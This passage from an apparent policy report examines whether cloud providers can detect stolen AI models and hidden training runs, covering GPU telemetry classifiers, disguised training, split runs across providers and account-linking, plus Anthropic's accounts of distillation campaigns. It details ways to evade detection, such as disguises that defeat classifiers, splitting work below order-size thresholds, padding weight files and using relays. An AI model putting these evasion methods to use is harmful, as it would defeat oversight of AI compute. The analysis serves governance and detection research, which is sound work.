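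These numbers are old for the field. The single-server tests used Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The team lacked the hardware to test full-scale training on its own machines, so it tested smaller adjustments to finished models and checked the results against data from the production clusters. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (April 2026) still cited the 3 and 21 percent figures. Newer work by Wilkins and colleagues supports the explanation for the gap but did not repeat the comparison between training and inference fleets. They also found that mixture-of-experts models have less distinct power levels than other models, partly because the choice of experts varies with the text.

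The averaging only works across many replicas. A customer with a single server has a jagged power curve that depends on a few dozen users.

Load on public services also follows the time of day. DeepSeek used 278 eight-chip servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. When demand fell at night, it moved some of them to research and training. A provider watching those servers would have seen inference and training on the same chips within one day. A customer whose users are programs rather than people may have no nightly dip, so a constant load does not rule out inference.

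### When one copy fills a rack

Large services are much easier to notice than this, because a big mixture-of-experts model can run on a single server, but only inefficiently. Each expert handles a small share of the tokens, so with eight chips, each chip holds many experts and reads a lot of memory to do a little work with each. Spreading the experts over 72 or 144 chips, an arrangement called expert parallelism, gives each chip only a few, and batching thousands of users together keeps those few busy. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) concluded that hosting large models of this kind effectively takes several linked servers.

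DeepSeek ran its 2025 service this way, with groups of 4 servers for prefill and groups of 18 for decode, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). One of each makes 22 servers, or 176 chips. Others can do the same on rented machines. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 12 servers with 96 H100s at a provider called Atlas Cloud. With 2,000-token prompts, each server processed 52,300 input tokens or produced 22,300 output tokens per second.

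This design creates heavy traffic inside the group. At every layer, each token's intermediate results travel to the chips that hold its experts and back again. DeepSeek calculated that V4-Pro needs 1 GB/s of link capacity for every 6.1 trillion operations per second to keep communication from slowing the chips down. A chip computing at 1,000 trillion operations per second would therefore need about 160 GB/s, or 1,300 Gbit/s. That is several times the average gradient traffic of a whole copy in the 70-billion-weight example. Chips rarely compute that fast during decode, so the average is lower, but expert parallelism can still produce traffic on the scale of training.

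Separating prefill from decode adds traffic, because the prefill servers must send each conversation's KV cache to the decode servers. With the uncompressed cache of 250 kB per token, a server processing 52,300 tokens a second would send about 100 Gbit/s. DeepSeek's models have smaller caches, so the actual traffic in the LMSYS test was lower.

How much of this a provider can see depends on the hardware. Shan and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB300 racks, which join 72 GPUs with very fast links, outperformed every other system they tested with V4-Pro in June 2026. They credit the rack's size, which lets the traffic between experts stay on those links. Servers with eight GPUs have to send some of this traffic over the slower network between servers, where the provider can measure it. The most efficient way to serve a very large model may therefore put less traffic on the data center's network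 than a cheaper arrangement of ordinary servers, although the provider knows the customer has rented a whole rack.

Traffic also stays within each group. In ordinary training on 8,192 chips, gradients have to cross the entire cluster, while a service with the same number of chips could run on 114 separate racks that don't need to exchange anything except, perhaps, stored caches.

### How many chips a useful service needs

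A thief can run the model on one server, but can serve only a limited number of users or agents with it. An agent is a program in which the model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. How conspicuous the thief is depends largely on how many users or agents it wants to serve.

DeepSeek, for example, reported that its service produced 168 billion output tokens in a day on an average of 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Analytics Vidhya gives the average speed per reply as 20 to 22 tokens per second, which implies about 93,000 replies in progress at once, or about 51 per chip. DeepSeek put the rental value of the chips at $87,072 a day, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

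SemiAnalysis' benchmark of DeepSeek R1, an early-2025 model with 671 billion weights, gives a much higher estimate. A B300 processed 1,779 tokens per second in total when each user received 50 tokens per second. The test used 8,000 tokens of prompt for every 1,000 tokens of reply, so only a ninth of the total was output, which works out to about 4 replies in progress per chip. An older H200 processed 982 tokens per second in *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, so a customer would need nearly twice as many H200s.

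| Replies in progress at once | H800s, at DeepSeek's 2025 average | B300s, at 50 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,500 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 7,600 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 25,000 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 13 even though the B300 is the newer chip. DeepSeek's users received their replies at less than half the speed. Slower replies allow larger batches, so a customer who can tolerate them needs far fewer chips. DeepSeek's users also sent fewer than 4 prompt tokens for each token of reply, and more than half of those prompt tokens were already in the cache.

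DeepSeek's average is too optimistic for small deployments because it relied on groups of 176 chips. The test of V4-Flash on AMD hardware is a better guide for them. At 64 replies per server, generating 1,000 replies at once would take 16 servers, with 64 accelerators in total. A real service would need somewhat more, since the test measured steady output with no new requests arriving.

A thousand agents running without a break work 168,000 hours a week, the same as 4,200 people working 40 hours each, though an hour of an agent's work is not worth the same as an hour of a person's. On the higher estimate, the agents would need about 250 B300s, which cost roughly $550,000 a month at $3 per chip-hour. Many legitimate companies could place an order of that size.

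Anthropic is the best-documented example of much heavier use. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure is Anthropic's own, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported the same count for Bloomberg. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the table supports only a rough estimate of 600 to 7,600 chips if the agents generate text constantly.

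Agents also spend time waiting for tools, and another Anthropic figure helps narrow the range. The company's monitoring software analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about 370 per second. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each made one about every 80 seconds. At 8,000 tokens of new prompt and 1,000 tokens of output per decision, the work would take about 1,900 B300s. Larger models or longer outputs would raise that number, and reusing cached prompts would lower it.

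The provider would notice an order of this size. A customer asking for 2,000 of the newest chips probably has to negotiate with sales staff, and one asking for 8,000 wants as many as Microsoft used to train MAI-Thinking-1. An inference customer that wants fewer than a few hundred chips is unlikely to stand out by size. Between those levels, much depends on the provider, because an order that is routine for one of the largest clouds could take up most of a small company's stock. These boundaries are estimates, because no provider in the studies cited here has published the order size at which it starts asking questions.

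They also assume that the customer buys everything from one provider. Someone who needs 2,000 chips for inference can rent 200 from each of ten companies, and each group of 200 is large enough for the arrangement DeepSeek used in 2025. The customer loses some flexibility in moving users between groups but very little speed, whereas Rahman's simulated training run across 34 sites lost more than 60 percent of its efficiency. Inference becomes conspicuous at between one and several thousand chips in a single account, and a customer can stay below that level by dividing the work among providers.

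## How well can chip telemetry tell training from inference?

The bill for a few hundred chips looks the same for training and for inference, so a provider has to measure what the chips are doing to tell the two apart. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether readings that Nvidia's chips already produce are enough.

### Nine counters, read once a second

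Recent Nvidia GPUs keep counters that software can read while a job runs. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of them: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory the job occupies, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and memory, and the amount of data passing each way between the GPU and the rest of the server. None of these reveals the customer's code, data or weights, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the job.

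The readings come from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were neither, such as scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining or idle GPUs. The models had up to 70 billion weights in the training runs and up to 671 billion in the inference runs. The runs were short, averaging five GPU-minutes each.

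Rahman and Tajdari report 162 distinct workloads, but their breakdowns add up to 152 in one passage, which counts 19 non-AI workloads, and 149 in a table, which counts 16. The run counts do add up to 1,404. The accuracy figures are based on stretches of runs rather than workloads, so the mismatch probably matters little for the results.

They cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 numbers for each, including averages, how much a reading varied, and how closely the power draw resembled itself a few seconds earlier. They then fit a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies a window using yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power draw varied by more than a certain amount. The trees differ because each is built from a different random sample of the data, and the forest combines their answers.

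A simple limit on how hard the chip is working would not be enough to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and compared how many operations each needed per byte of memory traffic. In 101, the ratio fell within the range for training. Prefill, the stage when the chip reads a user's prompt, could match training almost exactly, which makes sense because it multiplies large blocks of numbers much as a training step does.

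The pattern over time is more useful, because training repeats the same step. The version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose for practical use therefore first separates AI from other jobs using all the readings, then separates training from inference using only the shape of the readings over time, ignoring the absolute levels of power and memory use.

They also argue that nobody can disguise the fact that training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as running inference on it. This is of limited help because the counters show how hard the chip is working but not how many tokens it has processed.

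### How accurate the classifier was

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on runs they had not used to fit it, and it classified 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9 percent of the windows that came from training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of those that did not (its false-positive rate). Of the windows it flagged, 97.4 percent were training (its precision). Precision depends on the mix of jobs, and these figures imply that slightly over half the windows were training. A cloud whose customers mostly run inference would therefore get a lower precision.

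Rahman and Tajdari present these as results for ordinary jobs, but the figures come from 1,396 runs, and only 983 runs in the collection were ordinary. The other 421 were training runs that the researchers had disguised, so the 98.2 percent figure must include most of them.

The test runs probably included many repeats of programs already among the classifier's examples, which makes the test easier. A harder version, leaving out one ordinary workload at a time, gave an average of 97.6 percent.

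Clouds keep buying new chips, so the classifier needs to work on GPU models it has no data from. Rahman and Tajdari tested this with undisguised jobs by fitting it on eight GPU models and testing it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. It was right every time for eight of the nine models and 99.4 percent of the time for the B200 (their table gives 99.8 percent). Many of the programs were probably the same on every chip, so this is better evidence that the classifier works on new hardware than that it works on new customers. Classifiers fit on a single consumer chip were often right less than half the time on data center chips, so the variety of the data also mattered.

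### The older 95 percent figure

Policy papers before 2026 often relied on an accuracy figure of 95 percent that comes from a different task, identifying the type of neural network a job uses. The figure comes from work on the MIT Supercloud dataset, a public collection of monitoring logs from a research cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labelled 3,430 jobs and challenged others to identify which of 26 types of neural network each one used. Their own best method was 93 percent accurate. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) got above 95 percent by summarizing each whole recording instead of using one minute of it.

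All 3,430 jobs were training, so the data could not show whether a classifier can tell training from inference. Ansari nevertheless cites the 95 percent figure as accuracy in identifying AI training. Rahman and Tajdari cite the MIT challenge as evidence that classifiers can separate AI from other computing, which the challenge did not test either.

The figure may also be too high for the task it was measured on. Many of the jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the GPU recordings at random into fitting and test sets, so recordings from one job could be in both. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run in the same set.

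The MIT work showed that GPU readings carry information about a network's design, but that the first minute of a job is the least informative. No method in the original challenge scored above about 83 percent on data from that minute, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

### Training in disguise

Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that classification would get harder if customers tried to hide what they were doing. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that robustness against deliberate evasion "remains undemonstrated." Rahman and Tajdari published their test two months later.

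Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways, added the disguised runs to the classifier's examples, and tried again with something else. They ended up with 20 families of disguise, and in the last round the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught every family once it had examples of it. A real evader would probably use something new, so Rahman and Tajdari also measured detection with each family left out of the examples:

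| Disguised training, with no examples of that disguise | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Several GPUs in one server (4 families) | 99.6 to 100% |
| Mostly single GPUs (14 families) | 94% on average, 59% for the worst |
| Opponent who had studied the classifier (2 families) | 87% and 43% |

The average was 95.2 percent without the informed opponent and 92.2 percent with it. The 43 percent figure comes from only three variants of one disguise, so the true rate is uncertain. Before the classifier had any examples of this kind of tactic, informed opponents escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. A provider using such a classifier would have to keep it secret and update it regularly.

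This answers part of Ansari's objection. Detection can still work despite deliberate evasion on a single server when the evader cannot see the classifier or alter the readings.

### Why large jobs are harder to hide

Disguising a large job requires hiding the activity of every GPU at once, as well as the data the GPUs exchange. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier recognized these exchanges in training runs on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The nine counters do not measure traffic on the fast links between GPUs, so the classifier probably detected the exchanges through their effect on power draw and processor activity.

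Disguises also waste computing power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that four disguises they designed slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, depending on the disguise and the model. To finish on time, the evader would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips. The added expense is minor for a job on one rented GPU. If the same losses applied to a $260 million run on 60,000 chips, they would add roughly $100 million to $590 million, and the evader would have to place an even larger order, which the provider could ask about.

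A long run also gives the provider many chances to catch it. If each check caught a disguise 43 percent of the time and the misses were independent, the chance of getting past ten checks would be 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4 percent. The misses would not be independent, because a disguise that works once will probably work again on the same chip. But a large run uses many chips over many weeks, and each software update or restart could expose the disguise.

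False alarms also accumulate. At a false alarm rate of 3.1 percent per window, a provider that checked a GPU every 30 seconds would get about 90 false alarms a day if the GPU was not being used for training. Providers would have to wait for repeated flags before acting.

### From one server to a working cloud

Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs, all in one server. They expect training across many servers to be at least as distinctive because it needs so much communication. That is plausible, but large clusters differ from single servers in ways that could make detection harder. For example, Meta's method of smoothing its GPUs' power use would remove one of the patterns the classifier uses, and none of the studies described here tested a classifier against it.

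The inference runs did not include a service with many simultaneous users, which is a larger gap for cloud providers. This is the kind of job they most need to avoid flagging by mistake, and the 3.1 percent false-positive rate might not hold for it. Rahman and Tajdari also list data processing and predictive analytics as missing, and they tested only Nvidia chips, although clouds rent out chips from AMD, Google and Amazon too.

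Heim and colleagues had raised similar doubts about the earlier laboratory work, in which researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, used more uniform software than real customers do, and tested only a few types of hardware. They added that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari partly addressed the hardware concern by testing nine GPU models, but they also ran all the jobs themselves.

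Heim and colleagues proposed asking customers to declare what they are running, using a classifier to check the declarations, and having staff investigate unclear cases. A classifier that is right 98 percent of the time is much better suited to that role than to automatic reporting.

### Can the provider trust the readings?

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the counter readings being genuine. That is a reasonable assumption when the provider reads the counters from software it controls beneath the customer's system, but less so under a bare metal contract, where the customer's own software could report false numbers.

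The assumption is weakest when the chips' owner is hiding something, for example from a government inspector. Rahman and Tajdari say this case would need hardware that protects the counters from tampering, signs the readings before sending them, and confirms that nobody has replaced the monitoring software.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for evidence that would be available without such hardware. They send the GPU a calculation and time the result, which takes longer if the GPU is busy with something else. In another version, the inspector stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory and, at unpredictable times, requests a calculation that uses it. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the result comes late. With a 60 GB block on an H100, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds.

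These tests show that a chip is busy or that something else is using its memory, but not whether the chip is training or serving. Monfared and colleagues did not calculate error rates. Setting aside 60 GB of memory would also leave a customer with only 20 GB on a typical 80 GB H100. The method seems better suited to checking owners' claims that their chips are idle.

Gargiulo and Kulp instead measured a GPU's electricity use from outside, by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The most recognizable sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, probably because memory speed limits that step.

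Gargiulo and Kulp also tried their four disguises against classifiers trained without examples of the disguise being tested. The classifiers detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp overstate the earlier study's result, giving Rahman and Tajdari's average against unfamiliar disguises as 98.2 percent when the correct figure is 92.2 percent.

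Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but gave the detector no examples of training. He recorded sensor readings during the GPU's permitted work and flagged anything that departed from them. To limit false alarms, his monitor sounded an alarm only when it had flagged three of five consecutive windows.

In a day of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In separate tests, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows, including those where training was disguised in one of five ways. Kimpson used one H200 and a model with only 168 million weights, so these results may not hold for larger models.

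Kimpson's method depends heavily on recordings of permitted work. When he left a permitted job out of the recordings entirely, the monitor raised alarms whenever that job ran, so an inspector would notice the problem. But when he used an inconsistent set of recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Recordings that contained training could cause the same silent failure.

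A cloud provider could fit these sensors itself, since it owns the servers and customers have no physical access to them. No one would then have to trust the customer's software, but a regulator would still have to trust the provider. Kimpson's approach would be harder to use in a cloud because customers often change their models and software, and each change could set off alarms until the provider made a new recording. None of these studies tested the sensors on a whole server or a data center.

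### Jobs that are partly both

Some jobs are hard to label even with perfect telemetry. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to problems, software scores them, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, so if the developer puts generation and weight updates on separate chips, a classifier that examines one chip at a time will label the generating chips as inference, although they are part of a training run.

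Counting arithmetic operations gives a rough estimate of how much of the work could be generation. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains once on every token the model generates. Its share of chip time is larger because chips often wait for memory while generating. If they do arithmetic *s* times more slowly while generating than while training, generation takes *s*/(*s* + 3) of the chip time, which is half when *s* is 3 and 77 percent when *s* is 10. Discarding some answers before training would raise the share, and training on the same answers several times would lower it.

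These are illustrations, and none of the studies in this section measured the share for a recent model. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning runs. Each of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings contained at least one complete weight update, and Kimpson defined a training window as one that does. Under that definition, a chip that only generates answers does not count as training.

Heim and colleagues grouped reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together as "enhancement" and expected to tell the stages of a model's life apart partly by their scale. Scale will not work well for identifying a reinforcement learning run that uses thousands of chips. Traffic on the provider's network might be a better clue, because the generating chips must receive new weights after an update, while an ordinary serving replica loads its weights once. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, sending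 a full copy of the weights moves more than 800 GB each time, although developers can reduce this by sending only the changes.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is hard to classify when the job is small. A common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a square table of weights with *d* rows and columns, the add-on is two thin tables with 2*dr* weights in total, where *r* is a small number the developer chooses. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the add-on has 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent of the original table's 16.8 million.

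The forward and backward passes still happen, but the weight update, which Gargiulo and Kulp found to be the most recognizable part, finishes much sooner. The most effective disguise in both their study and Rahman and Tajdari's involved this kind of fine-tuning. Such a job can also fit on one GPU, so the provider can't identify it by the size of the order. Someone with a stolen model might spend a few hours adapting it and then serve it for months, so the provider would have only those few hours in which to detect training.

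### Which model is it?

Telemetry can sometimes reveal more than whether a chip is training. The MIT researchers could identify a network's type from its readings. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system, WAVE, that recognized families of inference jobs with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, but reading the detailed counters it needs made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. Such a classifier also needs labelled examples of each network, and a provider has none for a secret model unless the developer supplies them. Even with those examples, two models with the same architecture and different weights do nearly the same arithmetic, so their readings would be very similar.

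Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was not designed to identify models. Even an error-free version would give a server running a stolen model and a server running an open-weight model the same correct label, inference.

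## Why is a stolen model hard to pick out among ordinary inference customers?

Serving a model is a lawful and very common use of rented chips, so the fact that a customer is running inference is almost no evidence of theft. Correctly identifying a job as training is much more useful if the law requires companies to report every training run above a certain size. A customer who carries out such a run without reporting it is breaking the law, whoever owns the resulting model, so the job's type and size are most of the evidence needed to show a violation.

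Investigators can express the difference as a likelihood ratio, which is the share of guilty customers who show some sign divided by the share of innocent customers who show it. They use it to update the odds that a customer is guilty:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose everyone who secretly trains a very large model runs a job that occupies 10,000 chips for two months, and only one innocent customer in 1,000 does. Seeing such a job then multiplies the odds that a customer is secretly training a very large model by 1,000. Everyone who hosts a stolen model runs inference, but if half of innocent customers do too, seeing inference only doubles the odds that a customer is hosting one. If the provider has already narrowed its search to inference customers, seeing inference doesn't change the odds.

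*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists as an open question whether providers could use their records to detect malicious hacking in an inference job. Recognizing stolen weights is probably harder, because a hacker's machines have to reach their victims over the network, which may leave unusual traffic, whereas someone with a stolen model may use it to write ordinary software.

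### A good flag on 100,000 accounts

A provider might still hope to find some other sign that is more common among customers hosting stolen models than among honest ones. As an invented example, suppose a group of providers has 100,000 inference accounts, 10 of which host a stolen model, and a flag that catches 95 percent of those 10 but also wrongly flags 3 percent of the others.

The flag would pick out 9 or 10 of the accounts hosting a stolen model, but also 3 percent of the other 99,990, which is about 3,000. Only one flagged account in roughly 320 would host a stolen model. If each account took one working day to check, 14 people would need a year to check them all, while new customers kept arriving.

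These error rates are optimistic, because nobody has published a method for flagging stolen models. They resemble the rates Rahman and Tajdari reported for a classifier that detects training. Because it looks for training, that classifier would flag about 3 percent of thieves and the same share of honest companies, which is no better than choosing accounts at random.

For half of the flagged accounts to be guilty, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 percent, some 300 times lower. Alternatively, the providers could require two suspicious signs. If the second had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 9 guilty accounts and 90 innocent ones would show both, few enough for a small team to investigate. But the signs may not be independent, because the same honest startups may be young, pay from abroad, and connect through an anonymizing service.

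The figure of 10 guilty accounts may also be too high. RAND counted only one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, and those were public. If only one of the 100,000 accounts were guilty, the provider would still get 3,000 false alarms.

Very large clusters are much easier to screen. If the same providers had 300 customers renting clusters big enough for a frontier training run, the flag would produce nine false alarms. The providers could also skip the flag and call all 300 customers.

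### What real clusters look like

Published data from real clusters count jobs rather than customers, so they cannot directly replace the invented numbers, but they suggest a similar scale. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) analyzed a log that Alibaba released from a cluster that grew from about 111,000 to 155,000 GPUs. In 52.7 percent of the log's roughly 40 million usable job records, the job received GPUs but never became ready to compute. If the job records cover the same 185 days as the log's machine records, about 100,000 jobs a day became ready, and a 3 percent false alarm rate would flag about 3,000 of them every day.

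A provider could skip many of these jobs. In the Alibaba log, 78 percent of records were for a single accelerator, which could not hold a model as large as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. If jobs of every size failed at the same rate, skipping the single-accelerator jobs would reduce the total to about 22,000 jobs and 660 false alarms a day. There would be fewer investigations than false alarms, because one service may start many jobs and a reviewer would have to clear it only once. But the reviewer would need to know which jobs belonged together, and the field that identifies the job is empty in 89 percent of the records.

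Chip time separates a large training run from a small inference service far better than job counts do. Jobs in the Alibaba log requested 255 million GPU-hours over 185 days. A training run on 60,000 chips for 90 days would need about 130 million GPU-hours, or half of that total. A stolen model running continuously on 64 chips for all 185 days would use about 284,000 GPU-hours, or 0.1 percent.

Other clusters have a similarly lopsided pattern. *SAKURAONE* (2026) studied a cluster that one organization used to develop language models and found that most jobs were small, while large jobs used most of the GPU time. Earlier studies of bigger clusters had found the same. A provider that reviews only its largest customers therefore covers most of its chip time but would miss a customer running a stolen model that needed only a few servers.

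### Following the data in a split training run

A developer can try to hide a large training run among small customers by splitting it across accounts, which is called compute structuring. Reuel and colleagues (2024) called detecting this an open challenge. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers could recognize a split run if five assumptions hold. The table compares those assumptions with the situation of someone hosting a stolen model.

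| Seferis and Fist's assumption about training | The same point for a stolen model |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs | Any provider with one suitable server can host a copy |
| Providers can record each job's chips, duration, power use and traffic | The records exist, but honest customers produce similar ones |
| Providers can check who their customers are | They can, but a front company with genuine papers passes |
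| Providers may report large jobs to each other or to a regulator | A small service would fall below any limit on size |
| The developer wants a finished model within about 18 months | The model is already finished |

Seferis and Fist would count detection as a success even if secret training remained possible, as long as developers had to spread a run over three years or more to avoid notice. By then, the rest of the field would have overtaken the model. They also say that reporting between providers is only partly in place, and that the main obstacle is getting governments to agree on it.

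Seferis and Fist's method starts by sorting jobs. The provider asks what the customer is doing and labels the job as training if the customer says so. Otherwise, it compares the job's total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers with fixed limits. A job above all three limits counts as training, a job above one or two as possible training, and a job below all three as something else. If the legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total operations for this test, so that one-hundredth of a run would still register.

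The provider then adds up the operations in each customer's possible training jobs. It includes jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the work is going fast enough to produce a frontier model within three or four years, someone inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguise helps a developer less than one might expect, because the developer can add fake internet traffic to make training resemble a public service but cannot remove the arithmetic that training needs. They ran no experiments, so their results are arguments that the method would catch each way of splitting a run under the five assumptions.

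The low limits would also flag large inference customers. The method counts the operations a machine could have performed, and an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ per second at its peak, so about 390 of them would reach 10²⁴ in a month whatever they were doing. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect few companies to be involved and assume that an unnecessary inspection costs little. Someone hosting a stolen model on 400 chips might therefore be inspected, but the inspector would be looking for training and would find none. A service on 64 chips would take six months to reach the limit.

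The parts of a split run are recognizable mainly because data has to pass between them. If the developer runs them one after another, each part must start from the partly trained weights the previous part saved. A full checkpoint of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example is 840 GB. An investigator with logs from two providers could match 840 GB leaving one with 840 GB arriving at the other soon afterward. This match matters most when the developer uses several front companies, because Seferis and Fist's method adds up each customer's jobs and would otherwise count each company as a separate customer.

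If the parts of a split training run operate at the same time, they have to exchange gradients or weight updates. Each copy of a 70-billion-weight model sends at least 140 GB per step, or about 109 million GB over 780,000 steps. A method that communicated 1,000 times less would still send 109,000 GB, in bursts at regular intervals. Seferis and Fist expect providers to notice this traffic, partly because an ordinary training run has little reason to exchange data with the outside world.

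Two replicas of a finished model send each other no data, though both may have received the same file. For the 70-billion-weight model at 2 bytes per weight, that file takes a single 140 GB transfer, nearly 800 times less than the traffic in the low-communication training run.

Seferis and Fist note that their method would fail on training whose parts hardly communicate, such as when a developer trains the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combines them at the end. The traffic between the parts would then be as uninformative as the traffic between replicas, although telemetry might still identify each part as training. Researchers had tried this only at scales far below the largest models. Seferis and Fist were also reassured that the low-communication experiments they knew of had reached only about a billion weights, but Covenant-72B, with 72 billion, has since weakened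 that argument.

### What connects independent copies

Someone has to pay for each account that hosts an independent replica. A provider can connect two of its accounts if the same bank card pays for both, or if company records show that the two customers share a director or beneficial owner. But Ansari points out that a provider's billing records cover only its own customers. A bank might see one account paying ten cloud companies, but honest businesses also use several clouds, and the bank does not know what its customers rented.

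Front companies make it harder to link a customer to its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a company that resold access to American models and had no obvious connection to its parent, which Anthropic says was the Chinese AI developer MiniMax.

The thief also has to copy the weights to every provider, so files of the same size may arrive at several of them within a few days. This is weak evidence of theft if the size matches a published model, because every company that hosts V4-Pro receives roughly the same 800 GB. A file that matched no published model would be stronger evidence, but any developer with a private model would upload one too. The thief can also change the size by padding the file, sending it in pieces, or storing each weight in fewer bits.

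Shared front-end traffic is harder to avoid if the service has outside users. The load balancer at the front of the service has to reach every replica, so replicas at different providers may all communicate with the same few internet addresses. Each provider can see where this small amount of traffic goes, but honest companies that use several clouds would show the same pattern. A thief could also hide the front end behind a relay service that carries traffic for many other websites. A thief who only wanted to run its own agents could give each replica separate work and might need no common front end.

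Investigators looking for links between accounts can also be misled by coincidences, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. Three hundred customers make about 45,000 pairs, whereas 100,000 make about 5 billion. Suppose one innocent pair in a million has a suspicious link by chance, such as transfers of the same size in the same week. Comparing every pair would then produce about 5,000 false links among the 100,000 accounts and probably none among the 300.

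These links are therefore much more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. An investigator who already knew that one account hosted a stolen model would need only 100,000 comparisons and, at the same rate of coincidence, would expect a false match only about one time in ten. Finding that first account is harder and probably requires information that the provider does not collect today.

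### How similar abuse came to light

The best-documented comparison comes from Anthropic's own service. In February 2026, the company accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of copying the abilities of its Claude models through distillation, or training one model on another's replies. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic's terms forbid this use, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges in total.

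Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods and traffic with the same timing. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Request metadata led Anthropic to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The prompts were also revealing, because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

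*Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, says that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, described two warning signs in a CNBC interview. They are an account that sends thousands of requests where a normal user would send a few dozen, and a large number of new accounts appearing at once. Klein said it was very hard to stop the activity completely.

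A large network of accounts can avoid the first of those signs. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, so only the connections between the accounts would have shown that anything was wrong.

The time discovery took is harder to establish. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign produced more than 13 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including the three it had named in February. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. These periods show when Anthropic observed the traffic, which may have begun earlier. The higher totals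 may reflect better detection as well as more abuse.

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used in Alibaba's campaign, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization so it can act against all of them together.

All this is one company's account of its competitors. The three labs accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Adevărul reports that they and Alibaba did not answer CNBC's questions.

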